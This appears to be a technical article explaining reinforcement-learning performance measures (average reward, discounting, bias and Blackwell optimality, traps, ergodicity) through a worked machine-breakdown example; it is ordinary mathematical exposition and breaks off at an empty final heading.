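# Measuring long-run performance of reinforcement-learning agents in ergodic and non-ergodic environments

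## Agents, environments and the problem of a single score

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn to act from rewards. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and acts again. Much of the mathematics comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, which Richard Bellman, Ronald Howard and others developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Some tasks end, as a game of chess does, and the result is the score. Others, such as running a factory or routing network traffic, have no end, so comparing two programs means turning each one's endless sequence of rewards into something comparable. Several measures do this. They mostly give the same results in environments where an agent can repair its mistakes, but different results where it can do something that it cannot undo.

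### The loop of action, observation and reward

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the set-up very generally. A history is the finite list of actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. A reward function assigns a number to every pair of action and observation. Because the environment takes the whole history as input, the next observation may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago.

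A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and Abel and colleagues point out that under their definition agents and policies are the same thing. An agent that learns, changing its behaviour with experience, is also a policy, one whose choices depend on the history. The word "agent" is still useful for such a policy.

Most theorems assume a simpler environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A stationary policy uses a fixed rule that chooses an action, or the probabilities of each action, from the current state alone. The MDPs below have finitely many states and actions.

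Take a machine that is either working or broken. The operator can run it on a fast or slow setting while it works, but can only wait for the repair while it is broken.

| State at the start of the step | Setting | Reward | State at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 1 | Broken with probability 0.1, otherwise working |
| Working | Slow | 0.6 | Working |
| Broken | None | 0 | Working with probability 0.4, otherwise broken |

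The reward depends on the state at the start of the step, so a machine that breaks during a fast step still earns 1 for that step. If the chance of a breakdown rose with the hours since the last repair, and the operator could not see those hours, the problem would no longer be an MDP in the two visible states, though it would still be an environment in the sense of Abel and colleagues because the history contains the date of the last repair.

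### Why an endless reward sequence has no obvious score

The sum of the rewards, the natural score, cannot rank the machine's two settings because it grows without bound on both. On the slow setting the sum after *n* steps is 0.6*n*. On the fast setting it stays constant during repairs and then climbs again. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) treats an infinite total as not existing, and allows no comparison between two infinite totals or between an infinite total and a finite one.

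Stopping the sum at a fixed step requires someone to choose that step, and the choice affects behaviour because the best action then depends on how much time remains. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player shooting from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

Discounting is the more popular fix. It multiplies the reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no reward exceeds *r*max in size, the discounted sum always converges, and its size is at most *r*max/(1 − γ). Sometimes γ comes from the environment. If an outside event ends the process with probability 1 − γ at every step, independently of what the agent does, the expected discounted sum equals the expected ordinary sum up to that event. Otherwise the designer chooses γ, and the choice affects what is measured.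 At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of what it would count for now, so the discounted sum hardly reflects long-run performance.

The other old fix, which Howard examined in 1960, is to divide the sum of rewards by the number of steps and let that number grow. The limit, where it exists, is the long-run average reward, also called the gain. Unlike the discounted sum, it doesn't depend on any finite stretch of rewards, however good or bad. Abel and colleagues don't choose between the two. They define performance as any bounded function that expresses some statistic of future rewards, and give the average and the discounted sum as examples. That is enough for their purposes, but anyone comparing two agents still has to choose a specific measure.

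### Which states an agent keeps coming back to

A long-run average ignores every finite stretch, so it depends on where the agent ends up. Under a fixed stationary policy, the states of an MDP form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there returns with probability 1, and transient otherwise; *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives these standard definitions. In a finite chain, an agent that reaches a recurrent state visits it infinitely often, but it visits a transient state only finitely often. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside, and within which it visits every state infinitely often. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

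These terms describe a chain, so they apply to a policy and an MDP together. Classifying an MDP alone requires a statement about all its policies.

An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. Dewanto and Gallagher draw a three-state example with deterministic transitions. The agent has a choice only in the first state, and either action leads it to the last state, where it stays and receives a reward of 0 forever. That state is therefore the only recurrent class under both policies.

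An MDP is multichain if some policy has two or more recurrent classes. A small change can make a unichain MDP multichain. Suppose a unichain MDP has three states, where the first leads to either the second or the third, the second leads to the third, and the third leads only to itself. If the agent is also allowed to stay in the second state, the MDP becomes multichain. A policy that always stays there has two recurrent classes, one containing only the second state and the other only the third, and where the agent ends up depends on where it starts and what it does in the first state. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives another three-state example, in which adding a single loop makes a unichain MDP multichain.

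The other pair of classes concerns what an agent *can* reach. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from the first to the second. The policy may differ from pair to pair. For example, an MDP with three states in a ring, where the agent can either stay put or move to the next state, is communicating because the agent can get from any state to any other. It is also multichain, because the policy that always stays put has three recurrent classes of one state each.

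Weakly communicating MDPs are slightly more general than communicating ones because they can also include states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Suppose an MDP has three states. The first leads to the second whatever the agent does, and no action leads back to it. In the second and third states, the agent can either stay or switch to the other. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that in a weakly communicating MDP, all policies that give every action a positive probability have the same single recurrent class. In this example, that class consists of the second and third states. A policy that never switches between them makes each one a separate recurrent class.

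The unichain condition must hold for every policy, while the communicating condition only requires that some suitable policy exist, and *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) stresses this difference. Neither class contains the other. Both lie inside the weakly communicating class, and an MDP outside that class is always multichain. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) notes that in a unichain MDP, each policy's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. In a weakly communicating MDP, only the best attainable average is guaranteed to be the same from every starting state, and a suboptimal policy may do well from one state and badly from another.

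In a stricter class of MDPs, every policy keeps visiting every state. Some authors call these MDPs recurrent and others call them ergodic, though "ergodic" has several other senses.

The machine's MDP is communicating, because the fast setting eventually takes the machine from working to broken, and repair takes it back to working. Under "always fast", or any policy that picks the setting at random, the two states form a single recurrent class. Under "always slow", only the working state is recurrent, since a machine that starts out broken gets repaired and never breaks again. Every stationary policy therefore has exactly one recurrent class, so the MDP is also unichain. It does not belong to the stricter class, because the broken state is transient under "always slow".

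We now add a third state, scrapped. When the machine is broken, repair succeeds with probability 0.4 as before, the owner scraps the machine with probability 0.1, and it stays broken with probability 0.5. A scrapped machine yields a reward of 0 and stays scrapped. A state that leads only to itself is called absorbing.

The MDP is no longer communicating, because no action leads out of the scrapped state. It is also no longer unichain, because "always slow" now has two recurrent classes, working and scrapped. The MDP is not weakly communicating either, since that would require every policy to leave the working state for good eventually, and "always slow" does not. The best attainable average now depends on the starting state. It is 0.6 from working and 0 from scrapped. A broken machine has probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 of returning to work before the owner scraps it, so the best expected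 average from broken is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

"Always fast" does worst. Each breakdown has a 0.2 chance of sending the machine to the scrapyard, and breakdowns keep coming, so it ends up there with probability 1. Starting from working, it lasts 60 steps and earns 50 in total, on average. A discounted sum can still rank the fast setting above the slow one. At γ = 0.95, fast scores about 13.1 from a working start and slow scores 12, while at γ = 0.97 fast scores about 18.5 and slow scores 20. The order flips near γ = 0.963.

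### Traps and guaranteed-reward regions

The scrapyard is the simplest case of a trap, which is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which reward stays low whatever it does. A guaranteed-reward region is also a set of states that the agent cannot leave, but reward there stays high whatever it does. Formally, let *C* be a set of states in which no action has a positive probability of leading outside *C*, and choose a low reward level ℓ and a higher level *h*. Then *C* is a trap if every action in every state of *C* gives a reward of at most ℓ, and a guaranteed-reward region if every such action gives a reward of at least *h*.

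Both definitions consider every action the agent could take, whereas a recurrent class depends only on the actions a given policy takes. The working state is a recurrent class under "always slow" and gives a steady reward of 0.6, but it is not a guaranteed-reward region at that or any other level, because the agent can switch to fast at any moment and lose the machine.

Whether an irreversible change is bad depends on the reward available afterwards. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) contrasts a dropped glass, with only some glue at hand to repair it, with cream stirred into coffee. Both changes are irreversible, but people stir cream into coffee on purpose. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap by comparison with the best policy, as a state that, once reached, forces a relative loss that grows in proportion to time. The definition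 above is absolute. It counts a region of permanently low reward as a trap even if the best policy ends up there too, which lets us describe traps that no policy can avoid.

Suppose the slow setting also wears the machine out, sending it straight to the scrapyard with probability 0.001 per step. Every policy now ends there with probability 1, so the trap is unavoidable. Starting from the working state, "always slow" earns 600 on average before the end and "always fast" still earns 50, but the long-run average is 0 for both.

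Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. They use "unavoidable" more loosely, for dead ends that every policy has some chance of hitting. Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, so if the climbers put an infinite cost on death, every plan has an infinite expected cost. Expected cost then cannot be used to rank the plans, although some are plainly more dangerous than others.

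In the scrapyard as first described, where the slow setting is harmless, an agent that knows the table of probabilities can stay out of the trap for good by running slow from the start. But if the machine is already broken when the agent takes over, the agent faces a 0.2 risk of the scrapyard under every policy. Kolobov and colleagues therefore include a known initial state in their definition of problems with avoidable dead ends.

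In the remaining case, the agent does not know which environment it is in. Kosoy describes an environment with two states and two actions. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. The trap is easy to avoid in either environment if the agent knows which one it is in, but otherwise it must choose its first action without that knowledge. If it picks *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap with probability at least 1 − *q* in the first environment and at least *q* in the second, and at least one of these bounds is one half or more. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent can learn which action is safe only by trying one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their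 version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven, a guaranteed-reward region) and the other to low reward forever (Hell, a trap), and without further assumptions the agent cannot tell which is which.

An agent can also miss a guaranteed-reward region because it never tries the action that leads there. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) contains a two-state example, meant for another purpose, in which the first state has a reward slightly below 1 and the second has a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. One action in the first state moves the agent to the second with a small probability, and nothing leads back. An agent that never tries that action stays in the first state forever, with a slightly lower reward.

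Standard test environments seldom let an agent make a mistake it cannot recover from. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that an agent that loses an Atari game plays the same game again, so no mistake is final and the agent does not need to explore carefully. A robot that drives off a cliff may be destroyed before it can learn from the mistake.

### What a measure has to do

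A good measure should first give a definite, finite value for every policy and environment it is meant to cover. The discounted sum of rewards meets this requirement, but the undiscounted sum does not. The average reward meets it for stationary policies in finite MDPs, but in general environments the running average may never settle. Abel and colleagues therefore write their example with a limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, which always exists when rewards are bounded.

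Besides existing, a score should give different values to policies that differ in ways the user cares about. In Dewanto and Gallagher's three-state example, both policies have an average reward of 0 and collect a total of 2 before they reach the final state. They differ only in how soon the reward comes, which affects neither the average nor the total. This is not a defect for a user who cares only about the average reward in the limit. But if a task is designed to end in a zero-reward state, the average is 0 for every policy and can't be used to compare them.

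A measure should also describe the single run that the agent actually has. This demand is easy to overlook because most definitions contain an expectation, an average over many imagined runs. If the machine with the scrapyard starts in the broken state and is run slow whenever it works, its expected long-run average is 0.48, as computed above. The realised average is 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it is never 0.48. That figure is a fair description of the business for someone who owns a thousand such machines, but the owner of a single machine will never see it.

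Finally, it should be possible to estimate the measure from finite data. Each return to a recurrent state provides a new sample, but a run eventually stops visiting a transient state. Dai remarks that after the last visit, there is no hope of improving much on the estimate of that state's value. For an agent that must learn in a single run, learning about such states can conflict with safety. If a machine starts out working and stays on the slow setting for a million steps, the data confirm the figure of 0.6. But the machine never breaks, so the data can't be used to estimate how often a broken machine goes to the scrapyard.

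## Long-run average reward

If an agent receives rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, its long-run average reward is the limit of the running average (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ)/*m* as *m* grows. Most environments involve chance, so two runs of the same agent may have different limits.

The usual definition in Markov decision theory takes out the chance first. It replaces each reward with its expected value and then averages. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define the gain of a policy that starts in state *s* as

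*g*(*s*) = lim E[*R*₁ + … + *R*ₜ]/*t* as *t* → ∞,

where *R*₁, *R*₂, … are the random rewards and E is the expectation over runs. If a stationary policy on a finite MDP has a single recurrent class, the two definitions agree, because with probability 1 a run has an average of exactly *g*. If the policy has several recurrent classes, the average of a run depends on the class it ends up in, and *g* is only the mean of the possible results. This is why the broken machine with the scrapyard has a gain of 0.48, although every run has an average of 0.6 or 0.

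With one recurrent class, the gain depends only on the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. On the fast setting, the machine without the scrapyard works on a long-run fraction *p* of steps. It breaks down on a fraction 0.1*p* of all steps and comes back from repair on a fraction 0.4(1 − *p*). Breakdowns and repairs alternate, so these two fractions must be equal, which gives *p* = 0.8. The fractions of time in the two states, (0.8, 0.2), form the stationary distribution. The gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, whatever state the machine starts in. The slow setting has a gain of 0.6, so the fast setting is better by this measure even though the machine is out of order a fifth of the time.

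### Running averages that never settle

The limit of the average reward always exists under a stationary policy on a finite MDP. It may not exist if the agent has memory or the environment keeps changing. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple example in which the rewards alternate between blocks of 1s and 0s that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on.

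| Block just finished | Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The running average is 1/3 after every block of zeros and approaches 2/3 at the end of the blocks of ones. It keeps oscillating because each block, when it ends, makes up about half of the run so far. If the block lengths are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each new block makes up a smaller share of the run, and the running average converges to 1/2.

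The machine's operator could produce a similar swing by switching between fast and slow, with each stretch twice as long as the one before. The running average would then move between about 0.67 and 0.73 forever.

When rewards are bounded but their running average has no limit, the lower and upper limits can be used instead. The lower limit, or limit inferior, is the largest number *L* such that, for every ε > 0, the running average eventually stays above *L* − ε. The upper limit, or limit superior, is the smallest number *U* such that, for every ε > 0, the running average eventually stays below *U* + ε. The two are equal exactly when the ordinary limit exists. For the doubling blocks, they are 1/3 and 2/3.

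An agent has a high lower limit only if its running average stays high at all late times. It has a high upper limit if its running average keeps returning to a high level, even if the bad periods in between get longer and longer. If each block is ten times as long as the one before, the lower limit is 1/11 and the upper limit is 10/11. By the upper limit, this agent does better than the machine on the fast setting, which earns a steady 0.8, even though the agent goes through ever longer periods with no reward.

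Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) choose the lower limit in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that never stop learning, in environments where the next observation can depend on the whole history, so they can't assume that the running average converges. They describe their objective as a kind of "worst-case" long-term average. In work that counts costs instead of rewards, the upper limit is the cautious choice, so *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) concentrates on upper-limit criteria.

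When the limit may not exist, it also matters whether the expectation is taken before or after it. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start whether the agent gets the doubling blocks as above or the same sequence with ones and zeros exchanged. The expected reward is then 1/2 at every step, so the average of the expected rewards is also 1/2, but the average reward in each run has a lower limit of 1/3. Kumar and colleagues take the expectation first and get 1/2. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) takes the lower limit of each run first and then the expectation, which gives 1/3. For bounded rewards, taking the lower limit first never gives a higher value. It is also safer for someone with a single run, since no run in this example keeps its average near 1/2.

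*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) points out that the order of taking the expectation and the limit matters for single rewards as well as for averages. If a new flip of a fair coin sets each day's payoff to 0 or 1, the expected payoff is 1/2 every day, but almost every run has a payoff of 1 infinitely often, so the expected upper limit of the payoffs is 1.

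### The link with discounting

Multiplying the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as the average. The weights then add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average that favours early rewards. For the machine on the fast setting, this normalised value is (1 − 0.6γ)/(1 − 0.5γ) from the working state and 0.4γ/(1 − 0.5γ) from the broken state. The two values are 0.836 and 0.655 at γ = 0.9, and 0.804 and 0.784 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, both approach the gain of 0.8, and the effect of the starting state disappears. The normalised value converges to the gain for every stationary policy on a finite MDP, a result that the *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* credit to Mertens and Neyman.

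Outside that setting, Hutter compares the two measures in a different way. He keeps the discounting fixed and moves the starting point forward in time, so that the discounted value describes the future of an agent that has already lived for *k* steps. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … need not be powers of one number, but they must be positive, never increase and have a finite sum. If Γₖ is the sum of the weights from step *k* onwards, the discounted value at step *k* is

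*V*ₖ = (γₖ*r*ₖ + γₖ₊₁*r*ₖ₊₁ + …)/Γₖ.

Hutter proves that if the running average and the discounted value *V*ₖ both converge as *k* grows, their limits are equal, provided the discount weights never increase. This holds for any bounded reward sequence, so it doesn't require an MDP or any form of ergodicity. The result can fail if the weights are allowed to increase. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are zero on every step with reward 1, the discounted value is always 0 while the running average converges to 1/2.

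Either limit can exist without the other, depending on how far ahead the discounting reaches. Hutter measures this by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. His exact conditions use a related quantity, Γₖ/γₖ, which is constant for the weights in the first row below, equals *k* + 1 for the second and grows like *k* ln *k* for the third.

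| Weight at step *k* | Effective horizon at step *k* | If the average has a limit, must *V*ₖ have one? | If *V*ₖ has a limit, must the average have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ (ordinary discounting) | Constant | No | Yes |
| 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | *k* | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(*k* ln² *k*) | About *k*² | Yes | No |

With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is about 14 steps at any age. In the sequence with blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the blocks eventually become much longer than that. At the start of a late block, the discounted value depends almost entirely on that block, so it alternates between values close to 0 and close to 1, while the running average approaches 1/2. A horizon that grows in proportion to *k* covers more and more of these blocks, so the discounted value also approaches 1/2. In the doubling sequence, the blocks are too long for a horizon proportional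 to *k* to cover more and more of them. A horizon of about *k*² does, so the discounted value approaches 1/2 even though the running average never converges.

Hutter recommends weights like those in the second row because they don't require choosing a time scale in advance. An agent that has run for a thousand steps looks about a thousand steps ahead. He compares this with people, who at age *k* seldom plan for more than the next *k* years.

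His theorem concerns the value late in a run, so it doesn't imply that discounting and averaging lead to the same choices at the beginning. In the scrapyard example, a discounted sum with γ = 0.95 favours the fast setting when the machine starts out working. Once the machine is in the scrapyard, its discounted value is 0, the same as its long-run average.

The limit of a sequence of optimal policies can perform badly. Hutter describes an agent that gets nothing until it first takes a certain action, and then receives a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the step on which it acted. If the agent has a lifetime of *m* steps, it should wait until step *m*. As *m* grows, the best policy delays the action longer, and the limiting policy never acts and gets nothing.

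### Losses that leave the average unchanged

The main objection to the long-run average is that no finite stretch of rewards affects it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the first 10,000 of them changes the running average after *m* steps by at most 10,000/*m*. This bound is 0.01 after a million steps and approaches 0 as *m* grows. Kumar and colleagues describe two agents that are identical, except that the second takes the same action for its first 10,000 steps and does very badly. Both have the same long-run average reward.

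Some infinite losses also leave the average unchanged. An agent that forgoes a reward of 1 on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but it has lost only about √*m* after *m* steps, so its average loss per step goes to 0. A loss affects the average only if the total loss keeps growing in proportion to time.

The objection applies to rewards but not to actions. A few steps on the fast setting can send the machine to the scrapyard and permanently lower its average. One way to account for this is to score an agent from the history it has already reached, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) do in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. Two histories with the same rewards can then have different scores, because one may have made the better states unreachable.

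Kumar and colleagues accept the objection but expect it to matter less for agents that must keep learning. They describe an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss and gets a reward for heads, without knowing how likely each coin is to land heads. If the coins stay the same, every agent that eventually settles on the better coin has the best possible average, no matter how long it takes. If instead there is a fixed chance at each step that a new coin replaces an old one, a slow learner loses reward after each replacement, and its average is lower because the replacements never stop. This answers the objection for recurring slowness but not for a single bad start. Kumar and colleagues point out that even with coin replacement, the agent that wasted its first 10,000 steps gets the same average as the other agent. They hypothesize that limits on an agent's computing capacity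 may make a second criterion unnecessary.

### Bias optimality and Blackwell optimality

The older reply keeps the average as the first criterion and uses early rewards to break ties. The bias of a policy is the total amount by which its expected rewards exceed or fall short of its gain:

*h*(*s*) = lim E[(*R*₁ − *g*) + … + (*R*ₜ − *g*)] as *t* → ∞.

If the chain moves in a fixed cycle, this sum may keep oscillating, and the definition then uses the long-run average of the partial sums. (With several recurrent classes, each step subtracts the gain of the state the agent is in.)

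On the fast setting, the machine has a bias of 0.4 from the working state and −1.6 from the broken state. Starting with a working machine rather than a broken one therefore adds 2 units of total reward but does not change the long-run average.

A policy is bias-optimal if it has the best gain and, among all stationary policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state. Suppose a machine has only the slow setting, and the owner can install it in one step or in five, with no reward during installation. Both policies then earn 0.6 per step forever, so their gains are equal. The one-step installation has a bias of −0.6 and the five-step installation −3, so the first is bias-optimal. The difference of 2.4 is the reward for four extra steps of work.

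Policies have to be compared by gain before bias, because biases are measured from different baselines when the gains differ. On the original machine, "always fast" earns more in the long run than "always slow", but its bias from the broken state is slightly lower (−1.6 versus −1.5). This is only because each step of repair counts as a loss of 0.8 under "always fast" and 0.6 under "always slow".

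Bias optimality can also leave policies tied. The two policies in Dewanto and Gallagher's three-state example differ only in how soon they collect their reward, so their gains and biases are equal. Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, distinguishes them. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is a threshold below 1 such that the policy maximises the discounted sum from every state for every discount factor between that threshold and 1.

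The relation between the three criteria is clearest from the discounted sum itself. For a stationary policy and γ close to 1, it is

*g*/(1 − γ) + *h* + a remainder that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

For the fast setting from a working start at γ = 0.99, the first two terms are 80 and 0.4, and the exact sum is 80.396. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without bound, so any difference in gain decides the comparison. If the gains are equal, the biases decide it, and if those are also equal, the next term in the series does. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes the resulting sequence of criteria, from gain optimality at order −1 and bias optimality at order 0 to Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal at every order.

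Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise the proof. For a stationary policy, the discounted sum from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' discounted sums is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so there is a last value of γ at which any of these differences changes sign. A policy that is optimal at some γ beyond that value stays optimal as γ increases towards 1.

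*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to the length of a model's answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, short and long correct answers have the same undiscounted total. Blackwell optimality selects the policy with the shortest answers among those with the highest probability of success. With a smaller discount factor, the best policy might give up some accuracy for a shorter answer.

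### What the refinements cost

If the MDP is known, linear programming efficiently finds a policy with the best gain. Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy is harder. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe two earlier exact methods. One solves a sequence of nested equations, with three linear programs at each stage, or 303 for an MDP with a hundred states. The other solves a linear program whose coefficients are power series, and has no known bound on its running time. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either method.

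Solving the discounted problem with γ close to 1 seems simpler, but it is hard to know how close γ must be. In one example, the agent chooses among three actions at the start, and the reward is 0 forever after the first few steps. The first action gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 0, then 6, then −8, and the third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All three have a long-run average of 0, but their total rewards are 1, −2 and 8/9. The first action is Blackwell-optimal and maximises the discounted sum for every γ from 1/2 upwards. However, the third action ties with it at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that value may return the third action instead.

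Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it exists for every finite MDP and give an upper bound that depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the data. The bound leads to a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no assumption about recurrent classes, but it can be extremely close to 1. For the two-state machine, their formula gives a discount factor about 4 × 10⁻²³ below 1, too close for double-precision arithmetic to distinguish from 1. The fast setting is optimal on this machine for every discount factor, so the bound is far higher than necessary here.

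Bias optimality alone is easier to achieve. Once the optimal gain is known, a pair of nested equations determines the optimal bias and the policies that attain it. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) outlines an approximate method that replaces the MDP with a modified one. If the approximations are accurate enough, the policies with the highest gain in the modified MDP should be nearly bias-optimal in the original.

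A learner that doesn't know the MDP has to estimate gains from data, and these estimates almost never tie exactly. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies. The first has a gain of 2 and collects an early reward of 3, while the second has a gain of 2 + θ and an early reward of 0. The first policy is bias-optimal if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive, because its gain is then higher. No finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0, so a learner can never be sure that the first policy is bias-optimal.

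It can still make a good guess. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimates differ by less than a tolerance, then compares the tied policies by their bias and, if needed, by the higher orders. After *t* steps the tolerance is *t* to the power −1/4, which shrinks more slowly than the typical error in the estimates. After 10,000 steps, the tolerance is 0.1, while the errors are around 0.01. The algorithm can therefore recognise true ties despite the noise, and it detects real differences once the tolerance falls below them. Boone and Tuynman prove that in communicating MDPs, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy goes to 0, for every order up to Blackwell optimality. The algorithm chooses actions at random to gather data, so the guarantee covers the policy it recommends and not the reward it earns while learning.

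Knowing when to stop is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop after finitely many steps, with a chosen level of confidence that its policy is optimal, only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if its action in every state maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected bias of the next state. (In a communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect this comparison.) In the machine's working state, the fast setting scores 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1.6) = 1.2, while the slow setting scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The fast setting is strictly better and the broken state has only one action, so the Bellman-optimal policy is unique and a learner can stop.

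The same condition applies whether the goal is the best gain, the best bias or Blackwell optimality, so a user who cares only about the long-run average can't avoid the problem by dropping bias and Blackwell optimality. Boone and Tuynman suggest aiming for a nearly optimal policy instead.

Even then, the bias affects the cost of learning. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, consider a learner with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. To get within ε of the best gain in a weakly communicating MDP, their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

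*SA*(*H* + 1)/ε²,

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *H* is the span of the optimal bias, the difference between its highest and lowest values. On the machine, *H* is 2. If repairs took much longer, a breakdown would cost more and *H* would be larger, so the learner would need more samples even to find a policy with a good average. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that bias spans also govern the number of samples when the policy has to perform well under a range of possible transition probabilities.

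Bias-optimal policies can also help when only the average reward matters. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities from samples and chooses a bias-optimal policy for the estimated MDP. With high probability, the gain of this policy in the true MDP falls short of the best gain by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size.

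## Ergodicity: when one run reveals the average over all runs

The owner of a single machine sees one sequence of rewards, while the gain is an expectation over every sequence that could have occurred. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long enough run equals the average over many runs. The term comes from statistical physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to replace the average of a gas's behaviour over time with an average over all the states the gas could be in.

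When rewards are ergodic, in a sense defined below, the gain describes the run that the agent actually gets, and one long run is enough to estimate it. Ergodicity therefore justifies using the gain as a score, but it does not measure performance. The machine on the fast setting has ergodic rewards and a gain of 0.8, but a machine that spends nine steps in ten under repair also has ergodic rewards.

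Ergodicity also depends on the agent's policy. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) stresses that a long-run frequency in reinforcement learning refers to repeated runs of one fixed policy in one fixed environment. A year of data from the slow setting gives an average of 0.6, but the owner can't infer anything about the fast setting from it. An agent that is still learning has no fixed rule from states to actions, so the theorems below apply only to the stationary policy it may eventually settle on.

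### Ergodic chains and ergodic MDPs

A Markov chain is irreducible if it can get from any state to any other. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it, and a chain is aperiodic if every state has period 1. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a chain ergodic if it is both irreducible and aperiodic. The machine's chain on the fast setting meets this definition, since the machine can move from either state to the other and can stay in either state for another step. The chain on the slow setting does not, because a working machine never breaks.

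For an MDP, the definition must cover many policies. In *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner (2025) calls an MDP ergodic if every stationary deterministic policy produces an irreducible chain. This is the stricter class from the first section, which excludes the machine. The definition doesn't require aperiodicity, so an MDP can be ergodic in this sense even if none of its chains are ergodic in the sense above.

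Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses a much weaker definition. He calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and describes this as the least demanding definition. It is enough for him to show that some policies approach the best average without knowing the MDP in advance. The machine meets this condition because, on the fast setting, it keeps visiting both states.

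In a finite MDP, Hutter's condition is equivalent to the communicating condition. If one policy keeps visiting every state, then every state is reachable from every other. Conversely, if every state is reachable from every other, a policy that picks among all actions at random will keep visiting every state. The policy may need to be random because, as Ortner points out, a communicating MDP need not have a deterministic policy that connects all its states.

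### Ergodic rewards

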